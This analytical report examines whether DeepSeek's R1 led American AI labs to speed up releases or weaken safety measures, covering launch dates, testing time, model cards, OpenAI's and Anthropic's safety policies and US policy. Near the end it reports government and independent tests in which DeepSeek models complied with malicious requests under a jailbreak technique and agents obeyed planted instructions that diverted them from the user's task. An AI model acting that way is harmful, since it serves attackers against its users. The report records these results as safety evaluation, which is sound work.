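On the evening of the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the kind of promise one would expect if R1 was pushing labs to race. In a post on X, he praised R1, especially for its price, said that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and ended with "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) dates the post 28 January 2025, and Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* dates it Monday 27 January, presumably because of the time difference between India and the United States. Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI would accelerate some upcoming products, which is the natural reading.

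Altman did not say which products he meant or how much earlier they would come. No launch in the following months is known to have come earlier than a date OpenAI had set before R1, and the best-documented one came when OpenAI had said it would.

Altman also had investors to reassure. According to Axios, he wrote on the same day that "more compute is more important now than ever before" to OpenAI's mission, a belief investors had just begun to doubt. Shares in SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, fell 4.7 percent on Tuesday morning in Tokyo. OpenAI already had a launch planned for that week, so promising faster launches committed it to very little.

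### What counts as acceleration

A lab accelerates a release if the model comes out earlier than it would have without R1. If $T_0$ is the date on which the lab would have released the model without R1, and $T_1$ is the actual date, the acceleration is

$$T_0 - T_1$$

Outsiders can observe when a model was released ($T_1$) but not when it would have been released without competitive pressure from DeepSeek ($T_0$). The best substitute for $T_0$ is a release date that the lab announced before 20 January 2025. This substitute is biased because AI companies often miss their own deadlines, so a model released on its announced date may still have come out earlier than it would have without that pressure.

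A lab can also respond to a rival without releasing anything sooner. It can cut prices, let free users try a model planned only for subscribers, or change its product plans, for example by publishing a model's weights. These responses can give more people access to AI, but they don't shorten the time a lab spends building and testing a model.

The table covers the main American launches from late January to August 2025. "None known" means there is no public evidence of a link.

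| Launch | Date in 2025 | Plan before 20 January | What changed | Evidence of a link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 31 January | Around the end of January | Free access, then a fuller display of its reasoning | None known for the date, some for the changes |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | No public date | Unknown | It followed Altman's promise by six days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February | End of 2024 | It came late | None known |
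| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February | No public date | Unknown | None known |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February | No public date | Unknown | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | No public date | Unknown | None known |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | In development | Meta reportedly considered redesigning it | Press reports about Meta's "war rooms" |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April | o3 shortly after o3-mini | o3 came later than planned | None known |
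| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August | None | OpenAI decided to publish weights | Altman's remarks, though insiders also named other causes |

We can't tell from release dates whether R1 sped up Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because there are no earlier public target dates to compare them with. Grok 3 had a target date, but it was already late when R1 appeared, since xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had aimed to release it by the end of 2024. R1 might have prevented further delay, but nothing public suggests that it did.

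### o3-mini

OpenAI was already planning to release o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model, before R1 came out. The model's release came eleven days after R1 and four days after Altman's promise, so it is easy to mistake for a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI had shown o3 and o3-mini on 20 December 2024, and Quartz reported that Altman planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, wrote on the same day that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date, so Altman's timeline was probably a target and not yet a commitment.

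OpenAI's schedule for o3-mini became firmer on 17 January, three days before R1's release, when Altman announced that the company had finalised a version after outside safety researchers had tested it, and that he planned to ship it in about "a couple of weeks". Windows Central's *"It's very good": Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch o3 mini* (2025) reproduces the post. OpenAI released the model on 31 January, two weeks after the announcement.

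Before o3-mini launched, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* argued that the model was on schedule and not necessarily connected with R1. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, a newsletter report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had some interest in denying that a rival had rushed it, but its public statements from before R1 support the denial.

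R1 may have kept the launch from slipping by a few days, but this evidence supports no larger effect. "Around the end of January" and "a couple of weeks" are loose enough to allow a date in the first week of February, and OpenAI might have let the date slip in a quieter month. OpenAI had finished the version it meant to release, so any hurry affected the last steps of the launch and not the training.

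The model's scores show what OpenAI had ready when R1 came out. In its release announcement, OpenAI (2025) reports that o3-mini scored 83.6 percent on the 2024 AIME and 2073 on Codeforces at its highest reasoning effort. R1 scored 79.8 percent and 2029. R1 did better on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30.1 percent, while *Reasoning in High Gear* gives o3-mini 13.8. So OpenAI had finalised a model slightly better than R1 at mathematics and programming contests before it could have read DeepSeek's paper. Altman could also safely promise "much better models" because OpenAI had already demonstrated a far stronger one in December, when it reported a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3.

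### Price, free access and visible reasoning

R1 may have influenced how OpenAI offered o3-mini more than when it released the model. On 17 January, Windows Central noted that it was unclear whether people without a subscription would get o3-mini. Altman announced on 23 January that the free version of ChatGPT would include it, in a post that TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI later said this was the first time it had given free users a reasoning model.

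DeepSeek had been offering R1 free in its app for three days when Altman announced free access, and Tangermann, in *OpenAI Seems to Be Low Key Panicking*, called OpenAI's decision an "apparent attempt to compete". That is plausible, but the announcement came four days before the market fell, so Altman can't have been responding to the crash. If DeepSeek influenced him, it was through R1 itself. He may also have decided earlier and kept the news for a separate post.

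The price is also ambiguous. o3-mini cost developers $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. That was 63 percent less than the $3 and $12 OpenAI had charged for o1-mini, the small reasoning model it replaced. OpenAI's o1 had cost 27 times as much as R1, while o3-mini cost about twice as much as R1 and was roughly as good at mathematics.

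But OpenAI had been cutting prices for years. In the release announcement, OpenAI put the reduction since the launch of GPT-4 at 95 percent per token. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so that is a fall to one twentieth in about 22.6 months. At a steady rate, the 4.6 months between o1-mini and o3-mini should have left

$$0.05^{\,4.6/22.6} \approx 0.54$$

of the old price, or about $1.63 for input. The actual price was a third lower than that. Competition with DeepSeek could explain the difference, but so could a more efficient model, and prices don't fall smoothly from one model to the next. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had chosen the price before R1.

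There is better evidence for a change that OpenAI made in the first week of February, when it began showing users a more detailed version of o3-mini's chain of thought. OpenAI's reasoning models had previously shown only a general summary. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that this made it hard for developers to follow a model's logic and improve their prompts. OpenAI had accepted that drawback to avoid giving rivals useful material, and o3-mini still hid its reasoning when it came out about a week before the change. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, described the update as coming in the wake of R1.

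Tangermann, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's executives had said they would show more of their models' reasoning steps, as R1 did. The change made OpenAI's models easier to distil, and the company accepted this within days of its own launch, so it was probably under outside pressure. DeepSeek may not have been the only source of that pressure, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ also showed their reasoning, but they had done so before R1 and OpenAI had not followed them. This is the clearest effect of R1 on an OpenAI product that winter, and it did not bring any model out sooner.

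### Deep research and o3

If OpenAI released something early, as Altman had promised, and o3-mini was on schedule, the best candidate is deep research. This ChatGPT tool, launched on 2 February, searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. It ran on o3, which the public could not yet use directly.

TechTarget presented o3-mini and deep research together as signs of intense competition a week after DeepSeek's success. OpenAI had not announced a date for deep research, so it could have brought the launch forward without outsiders noticing. It could equally have planned to launch in early February. Six days is enough time to move an announcement but hardly enough to build a product of this kind. If OpenAI did bring the launch forward, deep research was already nearly finished, and the date probably moved by weeks at most.

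The release of the full o3 is evidence against the view that OpenAI hurried all its models. In December Altman expected to release it shortly after o3-mini. In February he said that OpenAI would include o3 in GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately, but in April he reversed that decision. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. The December plan was arguably kept in part, since subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan could use o3 through deep research from early February. But if OpenAI had been determined to release its strongest model before DeepSeek caught up, it would not have planned to withhold o3 as a separate product.

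By April, OpenAI's main rival had also changed from DeepSeek to Google. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI was trying to retake the lead in reasoning models, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten o3-mini on numerous benchmarks the month before. If OpenAI did hurry in those final weeks, competition from Google would explain it at least as well as competition from DeepSeek.

### The turn to open weights

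On 31 January, the day o3-mini came out, Altman answered questions on Reddit. When somebody asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research, he said he was in favour, and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different strategy. He also wrote that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was "not our current highest priority", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP.

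When asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, Altman called its model very good and predicted that OpenAI would produce better ones, but added that "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". This admission matters because, in the simple model of a race, a leader takes less care when it believes its lead has shrunk. It shows that the head of the leading lab shared this belief with investors and officials, but not whether he acted on it.

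By 1 April 2025, OpenAI was planning an open-weight model. Several people in the industry told Fortune (2025) that a broader set of factors had probably motivated OpenAI, although Fortune noted that DeepSeek might seem to be the direct cause. OpenAI released the models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August. Taboga describes them as very fast reasoning models that need little hardware and can run on consumer graphics processors.

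There is a fairly strong case that R1 influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and its chief executive publicly questioned that policy eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 for free. Without R1, gpt-oss might have come later or not at all, so it may well count as an accelerated release. It would be an unusual one, though, because OpenAI took six months to release it and was not trying to push the frontier with a model meant for ordinary computers.

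Taboga places gpt-oss in a wider pattern, in which American companies published open models after R1 while still earning money from the services around them. He compares this to software companies that embraced open source once they could not stop it. His other examples are Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, but both model families predate R1. Google released the first Gemma in February 2024, and Nvidia had published Nemotron models before 2025. Meta had been publishing Llama's weights for even longer. Of the companies that led in January 2025, only OpenAI clearly reversed its position on open models.

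### Inside Meta and Google

On the day of the crash, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, two teams were looking into how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, a third was investigating what data it might have trained on, and the fourth was exploring how to restructure Meta's own models. Executives reportedly worried that the next Llama would not match DeepSeek's model.

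Meta gave a calmer account. Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals* quotes a spokesperson who told The Information that Meta regularly evaluates all competing models and had done so since it formed its generative AI group. Both accounts can be true, because a company can evaluate every rival and still assign more people to one that has embarrassed it.

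If The Information was right about all four teams, they were trying to make Llama better and cheaper. None of their reported tasks was to release it sooner, and restructuring a model late in its development is more likely to delay its release than to speed it up. Llama 4, which came out on 5 April, was the first Llama generation to use a mixture-of-experts design like V3's. It is unclear whether Meta took that from DeepSeek, because the technique was well known and Meta may have chosen it long before January.

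The clearest sign of the pressure at Google is a memo that co-founder Sergey Brin sent to the Gemini team in late February. He wrote that rivals were moving much faster than before and that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, which cites the New York Times. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Brin thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. Fortune adds that he recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot of productivity". He also complained about colleagues who did the bare minimum.

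Brin's memo is direct evidence that a senior figure at an incumbent lab wanted people to work faster because of competition, but it is poor evidence that R1 was the reason. Brin named no rival in his sentence on competition, and by late February he could have been thinking of OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic as much as of DeepSeek. He had also been pushing Google's AI work for two years. Fortune (2026) reports that he was going into the office again in 2023, as part of an effort to get back to a "shipping culture". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about four weeks after the memo. Longer hours may have helped to finish it, but Google must already have done most of the work before the memo.

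Anthropic's public reaction was more about the spread of AI capabilities than about its own release schedule. In a blog post on the day of the crash, its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that anyone could now use R1 to turn a sufficiently powerful base model into a reasoning model. He concluded that AI capabilities worldwide "just took a one-way ratchet forward". Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* quotes both Clark and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, who said DeepSeek was "on par with where we were a number of months ago".

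### The pace before R1

Labs were already releasing models quickly before the DeepSeek shock. In December 2024, OpenAI made product announcements over twelve working days, starting with the full version of o1 and ending with a preview of o3. Willison (2024) listed other reasoning models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google had released since o1 appeared in September. Labs had therefore been competing over reasoning models for four months when R1 came out.

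OpenAI's own launches allow a simple before-and-after comparison:

| From | To | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o1, 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 57 |
| o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 75 |

The shortest gap between OpenAI's reasoning model releases ends with o3-mini, whose release date OpenAI had given before R1 came out. The next gap, which falls entirely after R1, is longer. These gaps give no evidence that R1 made OpenAI release reasoning models more often, though three gaps are far too few to show a trend, and the models differ in size and importance.

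For a broader comparison, Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. On that trend, the best score rose about 13 points in the year before R1 and 15 in the year after. The difference comes entirely from the first months of 2024, before the speed-up. Because the speed-up began nine months before R1, R1 can't have started it.

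A fitted trend like this assumes a constant pace after April 2024, so it would hide a smaller change in January 2025. Individual models' scores are a better check. Epoch AI scores o1 (December 2024) at 142.3 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0. That gain of 7.7 points in eight months equals 11 to 12 points a year, slightly below the trend. A later Epoch AI calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither figure suggests a jump after R1.

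Even a perfectly measured index could miss an acceleration of releases, because it tracks how good the best public model is. Imagine that R1 had made every lab bring all its launches forward by a time $\delta$ and changed nothing else. The index would reach each level sooner by $\delta$, and its score on any given day would be higher by

$$r\,\delta$$

where $r$ is its growth per year. With $r = 15$ and $\delta$ equal to one month, the gain is 1.25 points. It would happen once, after which the index would grow at the same rate as before. Two weeks would add about 0.6 points. Epoch AI's score for o1 alone differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables. The index is therefore good evidence against a lasting increase in the speed of progress, and almost no evidence about whether a lab shortened the final weeks before a launch. The reverse can happen too, since a lab that finds a better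 training method can raise the index faster while releasing models no more often.

### A second case in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 under conditions similar to those of R1, so the two cases can be compared. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga presents these launches as competitive responses.

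Nobody can train and test a model like Opus 5 in eight days. DeepSeek needed about eight weeks just for V3's training run, and V3 was much less capable. Anthropic must have had Opus 5 finished, or very nearly, when K3 appeared, so K3 could have affected the launch date but hardly the model. Some commentators go further and suggest that American labs keep trained models in reserve to release when a competitor gets close. Taboga considers the sequence consistent with such a strategy but points out that no public evidence confirms it.

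If labs did keep such reserves, a rival's success could bring releases forward at once without any change in the pace of research, and the public would see a race that was mostly a matter of scheduling. But a launch soon after a rival's is what one should expect anyway when labs release models so often. The table of 2025 launches has seven releases of new models between o3-mini and o3, leaving out deep research, which was a tool. They are separated by six gaps that add up to 75 days, or 12.5 days on average. If launches come at random at that rate, the probability that at least one falls within eight days of any given date is

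$$1 - e^{-8/12.5} \approx 0.47$$

The chance of at least one major release in the eleven days between R1 and o3-mini is about 0.59. This estimate is rough. It uses the release rate from the months after R1, which would be too high if R1 had sped up launches, and real launches tend to cluster around conferences and company deadlines. It also counts any major release, not only those that took first place, as Opus 5 did. Even so, it implies that a release soon after a Chinese model will often be a coincidence. Showing that Anthropic moved Opus 5 forward would require an earlier plan with a later date. OpenAI's earlier plan for o3-mini gave the end of January, which is when it was released.

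## Whether safety precautions were cut

An early release doesn't by itself show that a lab has cut its precautions, since the lab may have saved the time elsewhere. Outsiders rarely see the safety tests themselves, but four visible signs suggest that a lab is taking less care:

- Testers get less time with each model.
- The lab publishes its safety report late or not at all.
- It withdraws or weakens a safety commitment.
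- It lets its own safeguards depend on what rivals do.

Each of these happened at a leading lab between February 2025 and February 2026, but it is much less clear that DeepSeek contributed to any of them.

### Testing time at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically shortened its safety tests. The time fell from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

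A simple calculation shows what such a cut could cost. Suppose that a tester needs 30 days on average to find a certain dangerous flaw and is equally likely to find it on any day. The probability of finding it within $t$ days is

$$1 - e^{-t/30}$$

That is about 15 percent in five days and 99.8 percent in six months. To match the six-month figure in five days, the tester would have to work 36 times as fast.

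OpenAI in effect answered that its tests had become faster. When a journalist asked about the newspaper's report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety policy, which came out four days after the report. In the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs automated tests that can keep up. Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these tests measure the right things.

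This argument is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI released o3-mini 57 days after o1, which left no time for a six-month test. A computer can also repeat a known test far more than 36 times as fast as a person. But it is much worse at noticing dangers that nobody thought to test for, which long periods of human testing are good at finding. The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also makes deep dives optional. If a model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action.

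Reports differ on which rivals worried OpenAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the cut to competition, particularly from open-weight models by companies such as DeepSeek, but doesn't make clear whose explanation this is. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI instead.

The dates don't show that DeepSeek caused the shorter testing either. The comparison is with GPT-4, which came out almost two years before R1, and The Decoder likewise described OpenAI as having shortened its reviews since that model. Much of the reduction may have happened before anyone at OpenAI was worried about DeepSeek. To blame R1, one would need evidence that OpenAI spent less time testing its models after January 2025 than it did in late 2024. The outside safety tests of o3-mini ended before R1 came out, so R1 can't have shortened them.

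### Late and missing reports

When a lab releases an important model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model's limits and the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, for all major releases more powerful than the best existing models. It had made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

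Google said on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the documentation "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. Its stated policy was to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, after making the family generally available.

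A longer report appeared in late June, but the complaints continued. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered in April when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute had received the model.

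Google may have tested Gemini on time even though it published the model card late. If it tested the model as it said, the missing card didn't make Gemini any less safe for users. But nobody outside Google could check that claim, and a company has a stronger reason to test properly when it expects to publish the results on launch day.

Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI was also late, publishing the system card for deep research weeks after releasing the tool. This delay deserves more attention than it got, because deep research is the product OpenAI is most likely to have released ahead of schedule after Altman promised faster releases. If it did, we would expect the system card to be late. But the delay is only a hint, since a lab can fall behind on a document for ordinary reasons, as Google did.

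The case of GPT-4.1 is weaker. OpenAI released the model on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said this was because it "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch article reproduced by AllSides (2025). If that is right, OpenAI didn't break the White House promise, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a frontier model, and it had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models, especially at programming. It later opened a website for safety results and promised to publish them more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

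### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's new policy of 15 April 2025 contains the clearest link between one lab's safeguards and another's behaviour. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model at either level without sufficient safeguards.

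But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

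The reasoning is that strong safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can simply use another. Whether that is true depends on who the criminals are. Say that the rival's unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and that OpenAI's model creates a 1 percent chance with strong safeguards or 5 percent with weaker ones. (These numbers are invented.) If the two risks are independent, weakening the safeguards raises the total from

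$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.99 = 10.9\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 = 14.5\%$$

If the same people would cause the same disaster with either model, the total stays close to 10 percent. The clause is sensible in that case but dangerous in the first, and OpenAI's leaders would have to decide which case applied while a competitor was taking their customers.

The third condition also does little to prevent the race to the bottom that OpenAI wanted to avoid. If every lab promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful lab, the least careful lab would set the standard for all.

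R1 could not have triggered the clause, because it was below the High level by OpenAI's own standard. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and R1 was at best about as good as o1. OpenAI may still have had a future DeepSeek in mind. It wrote of "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" and of continual proliferation. An open-weight model is the most likely trigger, because anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards. That description also fits xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies.

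Anthropic had warned since 2023, before R1, that it might drop key parts of its own safety policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. OpenAI also made changes to its safety framework that had no obvious connection with rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) gave most prominence to the removal of mass manipulation from the critical risks. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm.

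### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

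Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with poor safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

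Version 3.0 still obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year:

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
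2. **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first commitment is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A rival as close as OpenAI is enough to cancel that commitment, however far behind DeepSeek may be. The second commitment depends on the least careful competitor, so a company like DeepSeek could matter most here, though the policy doesn't name it. If DeepSeek were about to build such a model and couldn't show that it was safe, Anthropic would no longer be bound by this commitment, even if OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards.

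Competition may not be the whole explanation, because the old promise was also becoming hard to apply. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. A company in that position has a practical reason to rewrite its rules, but also a commercial one, because keeping the promise might soon have hurt its business.

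Anthropic had changed the policy before, and not always for the worse. In October 2024, three months before R1, it doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made its teams test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. It justified this change by the kinds of attack it expected and did not mention competitors.

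thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open admission to a quiet breach. Anthropic has since softened the impression. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. But a company that is free to pause is also free not to, so this doesn't restore the old promise.

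### Who blamed whom

| Event | Company's explanation | Did anyone blame DeepSeek? | Did anyone blame competition in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Automated tests suit more frequent releases | TechBriefly did | Press reports did |
| Late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google had tested the model, and a full report would follow | No | Critics did |
| No system card for GPT-4.1 | It was not a frontier model | No | No |
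| OpenAI's adjustment clause | A careless rival could raise the risk for everyone | No | OpenAI did |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | A lone pause could make the world less safe | No | Anthropic did |

The near absence of DeepSeek from this table doesn't prove that it had no influence, since a company may have good reasons not to name a competitor it fears. But critics had no such reason, and they also pointed to other causes. Nolan and Kahn linked the missing reports to rivalry among the big technology companies and to the new administration's lighter approach to regulation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the pressure to be first had become more prevalent. DeepSeek added to that pressure, but there is no sign that it was the main source.

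The companies' own explanations also call for some caution, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that safety work is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed competitors in documents that gave the two companies more freedom.

### Signs of more care

The labs also took on new duties during the same period. OpenAI began to require a report on the safeguards for any model whose capabilities reach a dangerous level, in addition to the report on those capabilities. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies that oversee Anthropic, has been able to demand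 an external review at any time.

Google seems to have become more punctual in publishing model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model, so the card can't have been late.

The record is mixed, and the labs' reporting probably improved more than their promises did. Outsiders can use reports to catch a careless lab, but unlike the commitment Anthropic gave up, reports don't oblige the lab to stop. More safeguards also don't necessarily mean less risk, because as models become more capable, a lab has to add protection just to keep the danger at the same level.

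### How careful DeepSeek was

People who argue that American labs must race usually assume that the rival would be less careful if it won. DeepSeek did do some safety work. Its researchers rated R1 by itself about as safe as GPT-4o and found that it did better with DeepSeek's separate filter for risky requests. But people who download the weights can run the model without the filter.

Outside tests have been less favorable to DeepSeek. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software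 agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

CAISI is not a neutral source. The administration had ordered the evaluation as part of its AI strategy, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to announce that "American AI dominates". The comparison also included GPT-5, released 15 months after the GPT-4o version that DeepSeek's researchers had in mind, so American safeguards had time to improve. Still, DeepSeek had updated its model in May 2025, and a gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide for the models' ages or a biased choice of tests to explain.

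An independent study from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Security Stress Test*, also supports the finding. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and called its safeguards brittle. The assumption that DeepSeek is a less careful rival therefore holds up well for protection against misuse. These tests are much weaker evidence of whether DeepSeek would gamble on a system it couldn't control in order to win a race.

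The harm that weak safeguards allow also depends on what the model can do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It solved 32 percent of the difficult cybersecurity problems it was tested on, against 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI judged it about equal to GPT-5 overall, which doesn't establish that it had reached OpenAI's High level. If a later DeepSeek model reaches that level with safeguards as brittle as V4 Pro's, OpenAI could meet the requirement to stay more protective than its rival with very modest safeguards. OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk would then be the only serious limit on how far it could lower them.

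## How US policy language turned to competition

American officials described AI as a contest both before and after the market crash of 27 January 2025. To judge what DeepSeek added, one can check whether each order, speech or proposal came after the crash, whether it mentioned DeepSeek, and whether it had already been planned.

The answers aren't conclusive, because an official may be thinking of DeepSeek without mentioning it, and a planned document can change during drafting. But an order signed before the crash can't be a response to it. The crash is a better dividing line than R1's release a week earlier because DeepSeek seemed to have surprised the administration, as it had investors, according to Meyer (2025) in Fortune.

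| Event | Date in 2025 | After the crash? | Mentions DeepSeek? | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | 20 January | No | No | Yes |
| Trump's order on AI "dominance" | 23 January | No | No | Yes |
| Trump's "wake-up call" remark | 27 January | Same evening | Yes | No |
| Australia's ban on government use | 4 February | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vance's speech in Paris | 11 February | Yes | Not in his case against regulation | Main themes, probably |
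| OpenAI's proposals to the White House | 13 March | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| New name for the US AI Safety Institute | June | Yes | No, only adversaries' AI in general | Unclear |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | Yes | Orders tests of Chinese models | Yes |

### Orders from the first week

On his first day in office, Donald Trump revoked the main order on AI by his predecessor, Joe Biden. The revocation takes up one line of *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump justified the cancellations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and overregulation, and did not mention competition in AI. His party had promised to repeal the AI order in its July 2024 platform. R1 came out on the same day as the revocation by coincidence.

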